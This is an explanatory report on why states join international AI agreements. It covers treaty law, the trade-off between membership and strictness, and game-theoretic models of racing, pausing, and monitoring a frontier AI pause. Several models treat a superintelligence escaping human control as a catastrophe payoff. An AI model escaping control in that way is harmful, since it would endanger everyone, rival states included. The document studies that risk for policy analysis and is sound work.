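# Why states join international AI agreements: danger, cost, secrecy, and the choice between many members and strict rules

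## What it means for a state to join an AI agreement

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a commitment between governments about how they and the companies they regulate develop and use AI. These agreements range from statements of principle to proposed limits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. As of December 2026, the AI agreements with the most members required little of them, and no group of states had agreed on a strict limit on frontier AI.

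*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals and researchers' reasons for wanting states to act together. Harm from AI crosses borders, and states that compete may neglect safety. Checking compliance will also probably take more than one government, because the supply chain for AI hardware is global. Many researchers consider the existing initiatives insufficient because many of these rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

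### From negotiation to entry into force

States developed the rules for making treaties through long practice. Diplomats wrote them down in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever it is called.

Negotiators first settle a text and adopt it, which fixes its form and content but does not oblige any state to join. Every state that took part must normally consent to the adoption, but an international conference can adopt a text by a vote of two-thirds of the states present, unless the same majority chooses another rule.

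The next step is signature, which can be enough to bind a state to a routine treaty. More important treaties usually require ratification too. Until it ratifies, a signatory must only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and this duty lapses once the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. If a treaty capped the size of training runs, the computations that produce an AI model, a government that had signed but not ratified could continue most of its AI programme. However, rushing to exceed the cap before it took effect would arguably breach the duty.

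A state consents to a treaty's obligations by ratifying it. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, the time between signing and ratifying allows governments to seek approval at home and pass any laws the treaty needs. In the United States, for instance, a president needs two-thirds of the senators present to approve the treaty. A state that did not sign can often join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

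Even then, the treaty may not bind anyone yet, because it must first enter into force. The text usually requires a fixed number of ratifications, and sometimes requires that particular kinds of states be among them. If the text sets no condition, the treaty enters into force only when every negotiating state has consented to be bound. This can take years. The Vienna Convention itself opened for signature on 23 May 1969 and entered into force on 27 January 1980. Governments that want to act sooner can agree to apply a treaty provisionally in the meantime, which would matter for AI because the technology changes so fast.

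A state becomes a party once the treaty is in force for it. It must then carry out the treaty in good faith and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to. It may leave on the terms the treaty provides. If the treaty has no exit clause, a party can withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give at least twelve months' notice.

Cheating by one party also partly releases the others from their obligations. Under the United Nations convention, if one state seriously breaches a two-state treaty, the other may suspend or end it. In a larger treaty, each of the other parties may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes the position of them all. A secret advance, in which a state appears to comply but develops AI beyond an agreed limit, would probably count as such a breach, but the right to suspend is of little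 use to a government that learns of the advance too late.

### Treaties, declarations and technical arrangements

Many of the agreements governments sign are not treaties. Hollis (2020), in *Binding and Non-Binding Agreements*, drew up guidelines for telling binding agreements from non-binding ones for the Inter-American Juridical Committee, the legal advisory body of the Organization of American States. Hollis defines a political commitment as an agreement without legal force that establishes purely political or moral commitments. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on international law, is now working on its own definition. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, presented the drafting committee's version in June, which describes a written agreement between states or international organisations that "as such does not create any rights or obligations"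 under international law. The words "as such" leave room for indirect effects. For example, a court might use a declaration to interpret a treaty.

Non-binding commitments usually take the form of a political declaration. Twenty-eight countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI in November 2023. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the signs that governments had begun to take catastrophic risk seriously. No parliament had to ratify the declaration, and a government that ignores it breaks no law, though its reputation may suffer. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI (2024), by contrast, is a legally binding treaty.

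Titles are a poor guide to legal force. The 1984 Joint Declaration between the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong, for example, was a binding treaty despite its name. Lawyers look instead at the wording and the circumstances. Treaties tend to have "parties" that "shall" do things under numbered "articles", while political texts have "participants" that "should" or "intend to" do them under "paragraphs". Hollis warns that no particular word makes a text binding, and that drafters can soften even "shall", as in "shall work towards".

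Technical arrangements are narrower agreements that ministries or agencies make, often as a memorandum of understanding, to settle working details such as how two government laboratories will test the same AI model or share the results. They rarely need ratification. The word "technical" describes their subject and signatories but doesn't determine their legal force. In Hollis's scheme, an agreement between agencies of different states can be a treaty, a political commitment or a contract, depending on its terms.

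Governments have come to favor non-binding agreements. Forteau (2025), in *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements*, reviewed comments from some 50 delegations at the United Nations and found that the great majority remarked on the growing number of these agreements. Many wanted to keep the flexibility these agreements offer. United States policy has also moved toward them, according to the literature review *International AI Institutions*. They are attractive for AI because officials can revise a declaration or a testing protocol in months, but they give governments no legal claim on a partner that changes its mind.

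### Membership and strictness

Membership and strictness matter more here than legal form, which does not settle how much an agreement achieves. Membership, which scholars also call participation or breadth, means how many states an agreement binds and which ones. For a declaration, the nearest equivalent is the list of states that have endorsed it. Strictness, which scholars call depth, means how much an agreement changes what states do from what they would have done without it.

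Two hypothetical agreements, a Charter and a Halt, show the difference between membership and strictness. Under the Charter, 130 states undertake to publish a national AI strategy and to promote safety research. Nearly all of them already have a strategy and fund some research, so the Charter has almost no strictness, even if all 130 parliaments ratify it. Under the Halt, the two states that lead in frontier AI stop training systems above a fixed amount of compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on) and admit each other's inspectors to their data centres. The Halt is far stricter because both members must change their plans drastically.

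Which states join can matter more than how many do. If nobody else is near the frontier, the Halt covers most of the danger with only two signatories. A Charter signed by 130 states would cover very little of it if both leading states stayed out.

How strict an agreement is also depends on the member. If a state with no large data centres became the third to join the Halt, membership would rise by half, but no state's conduct would change. Two parties to the same treaty may also accept quite different burdens, because a state can join with reservations, which are statements that exclude or alter some provisions as they apply to that state. The Vienna rules permit reservations unless the treaty forbids them or they clash with its purpose.

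A good record of compliance also doesn't prove that an agreement is strict. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states generally comply with their treaties with little enforcement. But compliance is often high because states write treaties that require little they would not have done anyway. The Charter would have a near-perfect record from its first day for the same reason.

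### Why states join only by choice

No world government can order a state to join either agreement. A treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, and a treaty that one state imposes on another by the threat or use of unlawful force is void. A treaty rule can still bind outsiders if it becomes customary international law, and the UN Security Council can impose duties on member states, though the United States and China can each veto them. Governments can also press one another with trade measures or offer money and technology. But each government decides for itself, so a lasting agreement has to be one that states join and keep out of self-interest.

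Self-interest can give a state reasons both for and against restraining AI development. Some of the benefits of restraint are shared. Roussel and colleagues focus on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all relevant domains. They treat losing control of such a system as a public cost because it would threaten the developer and its rival alike. When one government restrains its developers, the risk falls for everyone, including free riders, states that benefit from others' restraint without restraining themselves.

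The other part is a contest, since a state that keeps developing AI while others stop may gain power over them. Roussel and colleagues represent the winner's advantage with a number, *W*. If the race ends safely, a state that wins receives a payoff of 1 and a state that loses receives 1 − *W*. Losing is therefore as good as winning when *W* is 0, perhaps because the benefits spread, and the winner takes everything when *W* is 1. *W* is higher when the rivals are more hostile and when a technical lead turns into a military one more quickly.

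The risk to a state that stops alone depends on how fast others can catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader, the state ahead in frontier AI, and a follower, the state closest behind. If the follower is six months behind, a leader that halts alone keeps its lead for 12 months. This is longer than the six-month gap suggests because the follower had been learning much of what it knew from the leader, and it has less left to learn from the leader as the gap closes. These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of any real country.

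### The prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, has two simple models of this situation. People who argue about AI agreements often have one of them in mind.

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed the prisoner's dilemma in the 1950s, according to RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). In it, the police hold two partners in crime, and each can betray the other or stay silent. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. The table below replaces the prisoners with two states. Each cell shows State A's payoff first, then State B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

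| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraining. Racing is better for A either way, and the same holds for B. So both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both restrained. A promise to restrain does not help by itself, because it does not change these payoffs.

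The coordination game assumes a different preference. Roussel and colleagues illustrate it with two friends who favour different coffee shops but would rather be together than at the shop they like best. Each does best to go where the other goes, so there are two stable outcomes. The table above becomes an AI version of this game if any race, by one state or both, carries a risk of catastrophe that lowers each state's payoff by 2 points.

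| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Now A prefers to restrain if B restrains (a payoff of 3 rather than 2) and to race if B races (0 rather than −1). Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, but the race is worse for both states. With these numbers, A should restrain if it thinks B is more likely than not to restrain.

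Scholars disagree about which situation states face. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI models, treats races for capability as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, another name for a coordination game like the one above. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because the assumptions that might lead the United States to race also imply that racing is extremely dangerous. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, either situation can arise, depending mainly on how bad a loss of control would be compared with the prize.

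In both tables, the worst outcome for a state is to show restraint alone, so the common argument against a one-sided moratorium does not help to choose between them. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, made that argument in 2025 when it objected that such a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and it may be right. The choice between the tables depends on what a government would do if it were confident that its rival had stopped. Gan's analysis suggests that even a willingness to stop as well is not quite enough, because a mutual race remains a stable outcome and a state that gains from joint restraint can still be tempted to advance in secret.

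Both tables simplify by treating a state as a single player that chooses once, but real governments face elections and can revisit a decision every year. The payoffs also reflect only what governments believe. Four influences on those beliefs do much to determine whether a state joins. Perceived danger lowers the value of racing. Compliance cost, which includes the growth and military strength a state gives up, lowers the value of restraint. Secrecy matters because a government wants to see whether its rival is cheating but does not want inspectors to learn its own military secrets. The terms of membership, such as who else must join before the rules apply and what outsiders lose, can make the same limit attractive to one state and unacceptable to another.

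## The calculation a government makes before joining

A government will join an agreement to limit frontier AI only if it expects to do at least as well inside the agreement as without it, which is called the participation condition. Each member must also expect to do at least as well by complying as by cheating in secret, which is the deterrence condition. Monitoring affects both conditions because it discourages cheating but makes membership more expensive. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, put both conditions into a single game in which a leader and a follower consider pausing frontier development together.

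The game covers the decisions at one review date. The leader proposes a monitoring intensity, *m*, the average number of times a month that monitors would uncover an ongoing secret advance. If the follower refuses, both states race. If it accepts, each pays *ηm* in advance, where *η* is the cost of one unit of intensity. Each state then either pauses or advances in secret, without knowing what the other has chosen. If only one advances and monitors find out in time, the other can restart its own programme or keep waiting.

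That last step matters because detection alone does not punish anyone. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of methods for verifying and enforcing AI agreements, treats detection as the endpoint and leaves the response open. In Gan's game, the only deterrent to cheating is that the cheat's rival will start racing too.

### Four outcomes and what they are worth

Each state gets one of four payoffs. It gets *C* if both states cooperate by pausing, *R* if both race, *T* if it cheats and its rival does not respond in time, and *S* if it waits while its rival advances.

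Gan builds all four from the same quantities. *Y* is the value a state puts on survival, apart from any power it gains from AI, and *Z* is the extra value of having strategic control to itself. If neither state breaks away, each gets a share *χ* (chi) of that control. Developing AI costs *c*, and pausing costs a smaller amount, *d*. The probability of catastrophe is *p*₀ if neither state advances, *p*₁ if one does and *p*₂ if both do. In a catastrophe, a state loses both kinds of value and still bears its costs.

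In the worked example, *Y* is 1, *Z* is 4 and each state's share of control is one half. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The three probabilities of catastrophe are 10%, 20% and 40%.

| Outcome | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, *C* | (1 − *p*₀)(*Y* + *χZ*) − *d* | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| Unanswered breakout, *T* | (1 − *p*₁)(*Y* + *Z*) − *c* | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
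| Contested race, *R* | (1 − *p*₂)(*Y* + *χZ*) − *c* | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| Waiting while the rival advances, *S* | (1 − *p*₁)*Y* − *d* | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

In this example, a state has the same share of control in a pause as in a contested race, so the two outcomes differ only in danger and cost. Pausing is worth 1.5 more than racing, with 0.9 coming from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from saved development costs. A state that cheats successfully takes all the control, which more than makes up for doubling the risk. The state that kept to the pause is left with only its survival, which its rival's programme endangers.

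With the payoffs in this order (*T* > *C* > *R* > *S*), the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Without monitoring, both race and end up with 1.0 when they could have had 2.5.

### The most a state will pay

A state that joins an agreement that holds gets *C* minus its monitoring bill, *ηm*. If it refuses, it gets *R*. It therefore joins only if *C* − *ηm* is at least *R*, which rearranges to:

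*m* ≤ (*C* − *R*)/*η*

Gan sets *η* at 27, so each state will pay for monitoring that produces at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. At that rate, monitors would take 18 months on average to uncover a secret advance. More intensive monitoring would cost a state more than it gains from avoiding the race.

### The least that deters cheating

A threat to restart deters cheating only if the would-be cheat believes its rival would do it. Restarting wins the rival back a share of control, but it costs money and makes the race more dangerous, so the threat is credible only if *R* is greater than *S*. In the example, a state that discovers a secret advance gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting, so it would restart.

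A state also has to respond in time. The response window, *w*, is how long a state has to answer a secret advance before it loses its position. At the start of the pause it is 12 months, because the follower would need that long to catch up with a leader that stood still. Gan assumes the follower would have the same 12 months to answer a secret advance by the leader.

The deterrence condition follows in a few steps. Findings arrive at random at an average rate of *m* a month, so the probability that none arrives within the window is e^(−*mw*), where e is about 2.718. The cheat gets *T* in that case and *R* otherwise. Its expected payoff is:

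e^(−*mw*) × *T* + (1 − e^(−*mw*)) × *R*

Complying pays *C*. The monitoring bill drops out of the comparison because the state has already paid it. Compliance is at least as good as cheating if e^(−*mw*) × (*T* − *R*) is no more than *C* − *R*, and taking logarithms gives:

*m* ≥ ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)]/*w*

The logarithm measures the temptation to cheat by comparing what a successful cheat and an honest member each gain relative to a race. In the example, it is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383, and dividing it by a 12-month window gives about 0.032 findings a month.

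This is a surprisingly low standard. Monitors at that rate would take 31 months on average to make a finding, and would catch only about 32% of secret advances in time. It is enough because a government that cheated would give up a certain 2.5 for a 68% chance of 3.2 and a 32% chance of 1.0, which is also worth 2.5 on average.

A government might not find this reassuring, because if a rival did try to cheat, it would succeed two times out of three. To keep the success rate below 10%, the states would need about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either would pay for. Even with the most monitoring they would pay for, a secret advance would succeed about half the time. The agreement therefore depends much more on the rival's incentives than on the monitors' ability to stop cheating.

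### Why an agreement needs both conditions

If the states in the example bought fewer than 0.032 findings a month, they might sign, but each would have reason to cheat. If the agreement required more than 0.056, they would refuse to sign. An agreement can work only between these limits, and both states prefer the lower limit because it is cheaper. Monitoring at that level costs each state 0.86 and leaves it a payoff of 1.64, compared with 1.0 from racing.

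Spending more does not directly increase intensity, however. A cheat can run a hidden AI programme by evading just one of the checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a rational cheat will choose the check least likely to catch it, so the overall chance of detection is roughly that of the weakest check. If the weakest check is the search for unregistered chips, for example, adding inspectors at registered data centres will raise costs without raising *m* much.

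Meeting both conditions also doesn't guarantee cooperation. The next table shows Gan's payoffs with monitoring at 0.04 findings a month, which is within the workable range. State A's payoff comes first. The figures are before subtracting 1.08 for monitoring from each state's payoff in every cell.

| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 2.50, 2.50 | 0.75, 2.36 |
| **A cheats** | 2.36, 0.75 | 1.00, 1.00 |

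Monitoring has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, but both states racing is still an equilibrium. On these figures, a state that has already signed should comply only if it thinks the other is at least 64% likely to comply. It needs more confidence to join, about 76%, because it pays for the monitoring whatever happens. With monitoring at the bare minimum of 0.032, even slight doubt about the other state would make cheating the better choice. Governments that distrust each other may therefore need to buy more monitoring than the deterrence condition requires.

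### Why the response window shrinks

The 12-month window shrinks during the pause because companies keep installing chips to serve customers and do safety research, and a state that decides to cheat can turn those chips to secret development. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples every year. Because research has diminishing returns, quadrupling the compute only doubles the pace of progress, so research capacity doubles every year.

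A follower that starts cheating later in the pause therefore catches up sooner, even though neither state's visible capability has changed. Catching up would take 12 months if it cheated from the start, but only 8.6 after a year of honest compliance and 5.7 after two. Deterrence depends on monitoring (*m*) multiplied by the window (*w*), so when the window halves, monitoring has to double to keep deterrence the same.

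| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Payoff after paying for monitoring | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The agreement fails when the necessary monitoring costs more than the states will pay. This happens 18.9 months into the pause, when the window reaches its critical length of 6.89 months. That length is the temptation, 0.383, divided by the maximum intensity, 0.056. At month 24 the states could still deter cheating if they spent enough, but each would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

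Plan A, the proposal that prompted Gan's analysis, needs much longer than that. It comes from the forecasting group AI Futures Project and would have the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. A government could not have spotted the problem by watching the capability gap, because it would look the same at month 24 as on the first day.

### What would make the agreement last longer

Cheaper monitoring makes the largest difference. If the cost halves, the states can afford to monitor twice as intensively, and the critical window falls to 3.45 months. Cooperation then remains possible through month 31.8 of a 36-month pause, after which the leader is due to restart before a cheat could overtake it. If the cost doubles, the states would need a window of nearly 14 months, which they never have, so they reach no agreement.

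Speed of response also matters. A state that learns of a breach may need time to assemble its researchers and restart training, and each month of delay leaves it less time to respond.

The two states can also agree to do the same amount of safety research and verify it along with the pause. Otherwise, the follower does less than the leader. In Gan's simulation, matching the leader's effort over a 36-month pause lowers the risk of catastrophe by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. The same proportional cut to the example's 10% risk raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes slightly less tempting and monitoring slightly more worth paying for, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

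| Change to the example | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month in which both states would cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 7.89 | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Both states do the same safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |

Close rivals have a harder time cooperating. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. No agreement could begin at the original price, but one could at half that price. If the two states are also equal in capability, whichever one cheats is ahead immediately. Monitoring could then help only if a lead had to reach a certain size to be decisive. If that size were 12 months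 of full-speed progress, cooperation would last until month 12.4, but if it were six months, cooperation could never start.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

Gan acknowledges that the payoffs are illustrative and that no evidence guides the values for survival and control. The timings come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which estimated that the United States was four to eight months ahead of China and that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. These estimates are judgments, but the size of the lead fits other evidence. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. US government evaluators put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's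 *China is falling behind in the AI race* (2026).

The catch-up time is harder to check because it depends on how much of the follower's progress comes from learning from the leader, which nobody has measured directly. Gan's model implies a share of 81% at the start. If the share were 41%, the follower would catch up faster and cooperation would end at month 2.5 instead of 18.9.

Compute may also grow more slowly than the model assumes. The model has it doubling every six months, or quadrupling in a year, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimated that the world's stock tripled in 2025. Slower growth would give an agreement more time. States could slow it further by limiting new data centres, but some supporters of a slowdown would rather keep building. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* (2026), by one of the plan's co-authors, argues that extra compute would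 let developers use safer but less efficient methods. To reduce the danger if the deal collapsed, the United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada. Neither country could defend its centres there, but each could destroy them before the other seized them.

Gan assumes that a cheating follower runs its normal research effort at full speed, but a secret programme might be smaller. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites a colleague's median estimate that a competent covert project in China could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. A programme that small might take longer to catch up. The difference may be less than it seems, though, because in Gan's model the follower's own research achieves only as much as the leader could with 1.7% of its compute.

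The model probably oversimplifies the cost of monitoring, which it holds constant while compute multiplies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expects that monitoring more compute will cost more, and that states will probably have to monitor much more of it over time. Rising costs would end cooperation sooner than in the model. The model also counts only the resources spent on monitoring and leaves out the military secrets inspectors might learn, which could matter more to a government. Inspection findings in the model are always true and public, but real inspectors would face ambiguous evidence and false alarms.

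A more basic assumption is that being overtaken is decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader. But if the leader waits out the full 36 months and then restarts, it is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. The game therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a state could use it for a cyberattack or to coerce its rival. If all that mattered was reaching that level of AI first, this follower would have little to gain from cheating, and the leader would have much less reason to worry about the window.

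A successful cheat might also do worse than an honest member, as in the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). Gan's numbers are close to this case. If a single secret programme carried a 34% risk of catastrophe instead of 20%, an unanswered breakout would be worth 2.5, the same as cooperation. Above that risk, deterrence would not require monitoring, although states might still want it for reassurance.

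A simpler model reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In *Part III* of a study of AI chips that could prove how their owners use them, Aarne and Petrie (2025) set the value of cooperation at 1 and the value of losing a race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. A state then has no reason to cheat if the value of winning, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe and by the cheat's chance of winning, is less than 1. If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a state would cheat only if it expected to win at least 74% of the time. Aarne and Petrie think fast detection could make such good odds very unlikely. But if winning is worth 2, the threshold drops to 56%, only slightly better than even. Their model also leaves out the cost of monitoring, so it cannot show when states would refuse an agreement because checking compliance is too expensive.

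Both models have only two players. In Gan's game, the state that is harder to deter sets the minimum level of monitoring, and the state with less to gain sets the maximum. One state can set both. If the leader expected to win 55% of the control in a contested race, the follower would have less to gain from cooperating and more to gain from cheating, and the agreement would end at month 10.8. A third member with its own advanced programme could narrow the range of monitoring levels further, though it might also share the cost. The game doesn't include a state that stays outside the agreement and keeps developing AI.

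The results depend most on the level of danger, which Roussel and colleagues allow to vary in their model. Gan's worked example has a 40% risk of catastrophe in a race and 10% in a pause, but the simulation that produced the timings gives 80% and 2.3%. With the simulation's figures, racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower win than restart. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring can deter cheating until about six months of safety research have made a race survivable, and the agreement then works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder version, with a 28% risk in a race, the leader would restart at once, but the states have so little to gain from cooperating that the agreement ends at month 0.1.

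## How the size and nearness of the danger change the calculation

Because Gan's results depend so much on the level of danger, it matters what a government means by calling the danger imminent. It may mean that a catastrophe would be severe, is likely, or could happen soon, each of which is a reason to stop. But it may also mean that superintelligence will soon give some state an advantage over others, which is a reason to race.

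An invented example shows how much timing can matter. Suppose a government values winning at 100 and a catastrophe at −500, and thinks that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The expected gain from racing is then 85 and the expected loss is 75. Suppose also that each year of delay makes an outcome matter 20% less to the government. If the prize is two years away and the catastrophe ten, the gain shrinks to 54 and the loss to 8, so racing is worth about 46. If the dates are reversed, racing is worth about −39, even though the catastrophe is just as severe and just as likely.

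Governments tend to favour the near future. Roussel and colleagues point out that a US president faces an election every four years, which can put short-term decisions ahead of the country's long-term interest. Ordinary people do too. The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* describes an experiment in which players cooperated less when the reward was a few weeks away, and less still when the benefit would go to future generations.

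The gains from AI may also become visible before the danger does. Gan's simulation covers an 18-month sprint from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and it assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. A government in that position could see large gains for more than a year while the risk still looked modest. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) expects the race between the United States and China to intensify with the approach of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human cognitive work.

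### How severe a catastrophe must be before states stop

Greater danger generally favours restraint in models of the AI race. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that two countries are more likely to speed up when the benefit of being first exceeds the risk they perceive. If the perceived risk is larger, cooperation is more stable, though the countries may still race. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds risks that accumulate during the race and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

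Roussel and colleagues calculate how severe the catastrophe would have to be. In their model, two states each choose once, either to race or to pause. A safe win is worth 1 and, if the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0. If superintelligence escapes control, both states get −*C*, so when *C* is 1, losing control is as far below defeat as victory is above it. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing the catastrophe, while one that pauses and wins has none. Because a state can pause and still win, a pause in this model is closer to putting safety first than to giving up the technology.

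Racing improves a state's chance of winning by an amount that depends on *σ* (sigma), which measures how unpredictable the contest is. If the rival pauses, racing multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(0.15/*σ*). When *σ* is 0.1, this multiplies the odds by about 4.5, so a state level with its rival goes from a 50% chance of winning to 82%.

That state gets 0.5 on average if both pause. If it races while its rival pauses, it gets 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), which is less than 0.5 once *C* is above 1.6. It then prefers to pause as long as its rival does too. If its rival races, the state would pause only if *C* were above 8.9, because pausing cuts its chance of winning to 18% and leaves it exposed to the rival's mistakes.

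The outcome also depends on the gap between the states. The table shows what the formulas of Roussel and colleagues give for three gaps, each expressed as the leader's chance of winning if both states do the same thing.

| Leader's chance of winning | Both race | Restraint needs trust | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no gap) | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
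| 73% | *C* below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | *C* below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

When restraint depends on trust, the states are in a coordination game. Greater danger reduces the trust needed, even when it isn't great enough to make a pause the only stable outcome. If *C* is 2, a state that is level with its rival should pause only if it thinks the rival is at least 79% likely to pause. That threshold falls to 48% if *C* is 3 and to 20% if *C* is 5.

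The leader pauses alone when it is far ahead, because it will probably win anyway and so gains little from cutting corners. The follower still has a reason to race, because it will probably lose unless it takes a risk, and the leader's caution gives it a chance to catch up.

### Why confidence in superintelligence favours racing

Roussel and colleagues interpret *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. When *σ* is low, a small advantage nearly guarantees victory, so states gain by cutting corners. If *σ* doubles to 0.2, a state that races while an equal rival pauses has only a 68% chance of winning. Mutual restraint then becomes stable at a *C* of 0.8 and the only stable outcome at 2.2. On this reading, a breakthrough that convinced both governments that superintelligence was within reach could start a race even if their view of the danger stayed the same.

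The mathematics doesn't quite support that reading. One of the states always wins in the model, so *σ* measures how much luck decides the winner. If the states doubted that anyone could build superintelligence, both the prize and the danger would shrink, which the model does not cover. The result is still plausible for states that are confident about the route to superintelligence and can see who is ahead.

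Sharing the benefits would have a similar effect. If a losing state kept 30% of the value of winning, the two thresholds for equal states would fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9.

The 15% risk is an assumption that Roussel and colleagues chose after looking at forecasts of human extinction, which often have a median of around 5%, and at a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. An older survey put the risk of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%.

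In this model, a state runs more risk only by racing faster, so a higher risk would not simply make restraint easier. With a 30% risk, mutual restraint between equals becomes stable at a *C* of 0.6, but neither state would pause alone unless *C* were above 21. If racing were more dangerous without being faster, both thresholds would fall.

### Racing and pacing as the hazard grows

Real governments can change course as they learn what a rival is doing. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two rivals that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. The rivals are profit-maximising firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

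In this model, safety research moves a safety line forward at a steady speed, *g*, a fraction of the fastest possible speed of development. There is no risk while the more advanced firm stays at or below the line. If that firm goes beyond it, a disaster can happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard (the rate at which disasters occur) may rise with distance from the line. Pacing means the firms advance together, keeping to the line as it moves, while racing means they develop at full speed.

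A firm's profit grows at a rate *α* (alpha) with its own progress and shrinks at a lower rate, *β* (beta), with its rival's. If both firms pace, each loses (1 − *g*)*α* of growth from its own slowdown but gets (1 − *g*)*β* back from its rival's. A firm that paces alone gets nothing back. Fudenberg and Koh compare these losses with the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety line as costly as the real, changing hazard does. In the example below, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half.

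| Effective hazard | Range in the example | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 1 | Pacing only |

At a low hazard, the firms prefer to race even if both would keep a promise to pace. At a high hazard, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm with a lead would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never slows. An agreement could do the most good between these two limits, where each firm would prefer that both pace but they may be stuck in a race. If the effective hazard in the example is 0.9, a firm with a small lead gets 0.3448 by racing against a rival that always races and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up, and this small difference is enough to keep the race going.

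The gap between the limits is (1 − *g*)*β*, so it is widest when each side's progress does the other the most harm. Faster safety research narrows the gap and lowers both limits because pacing then requires less slowing down. If *g* rises to 0.9, the limits in the example fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Patience also strengthens the case for pacing where the hazard rises with distance, because much of the danger comes late in a race.

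However, firms do not always hold back when the hazard is high. If they are already far beyond the safety line, they would have to wait a long time for it to catch up, and during that time they would still be in danger and would not grow, so they keep racing. States that delay an agreement until the danger is obvious might end up in the same position.

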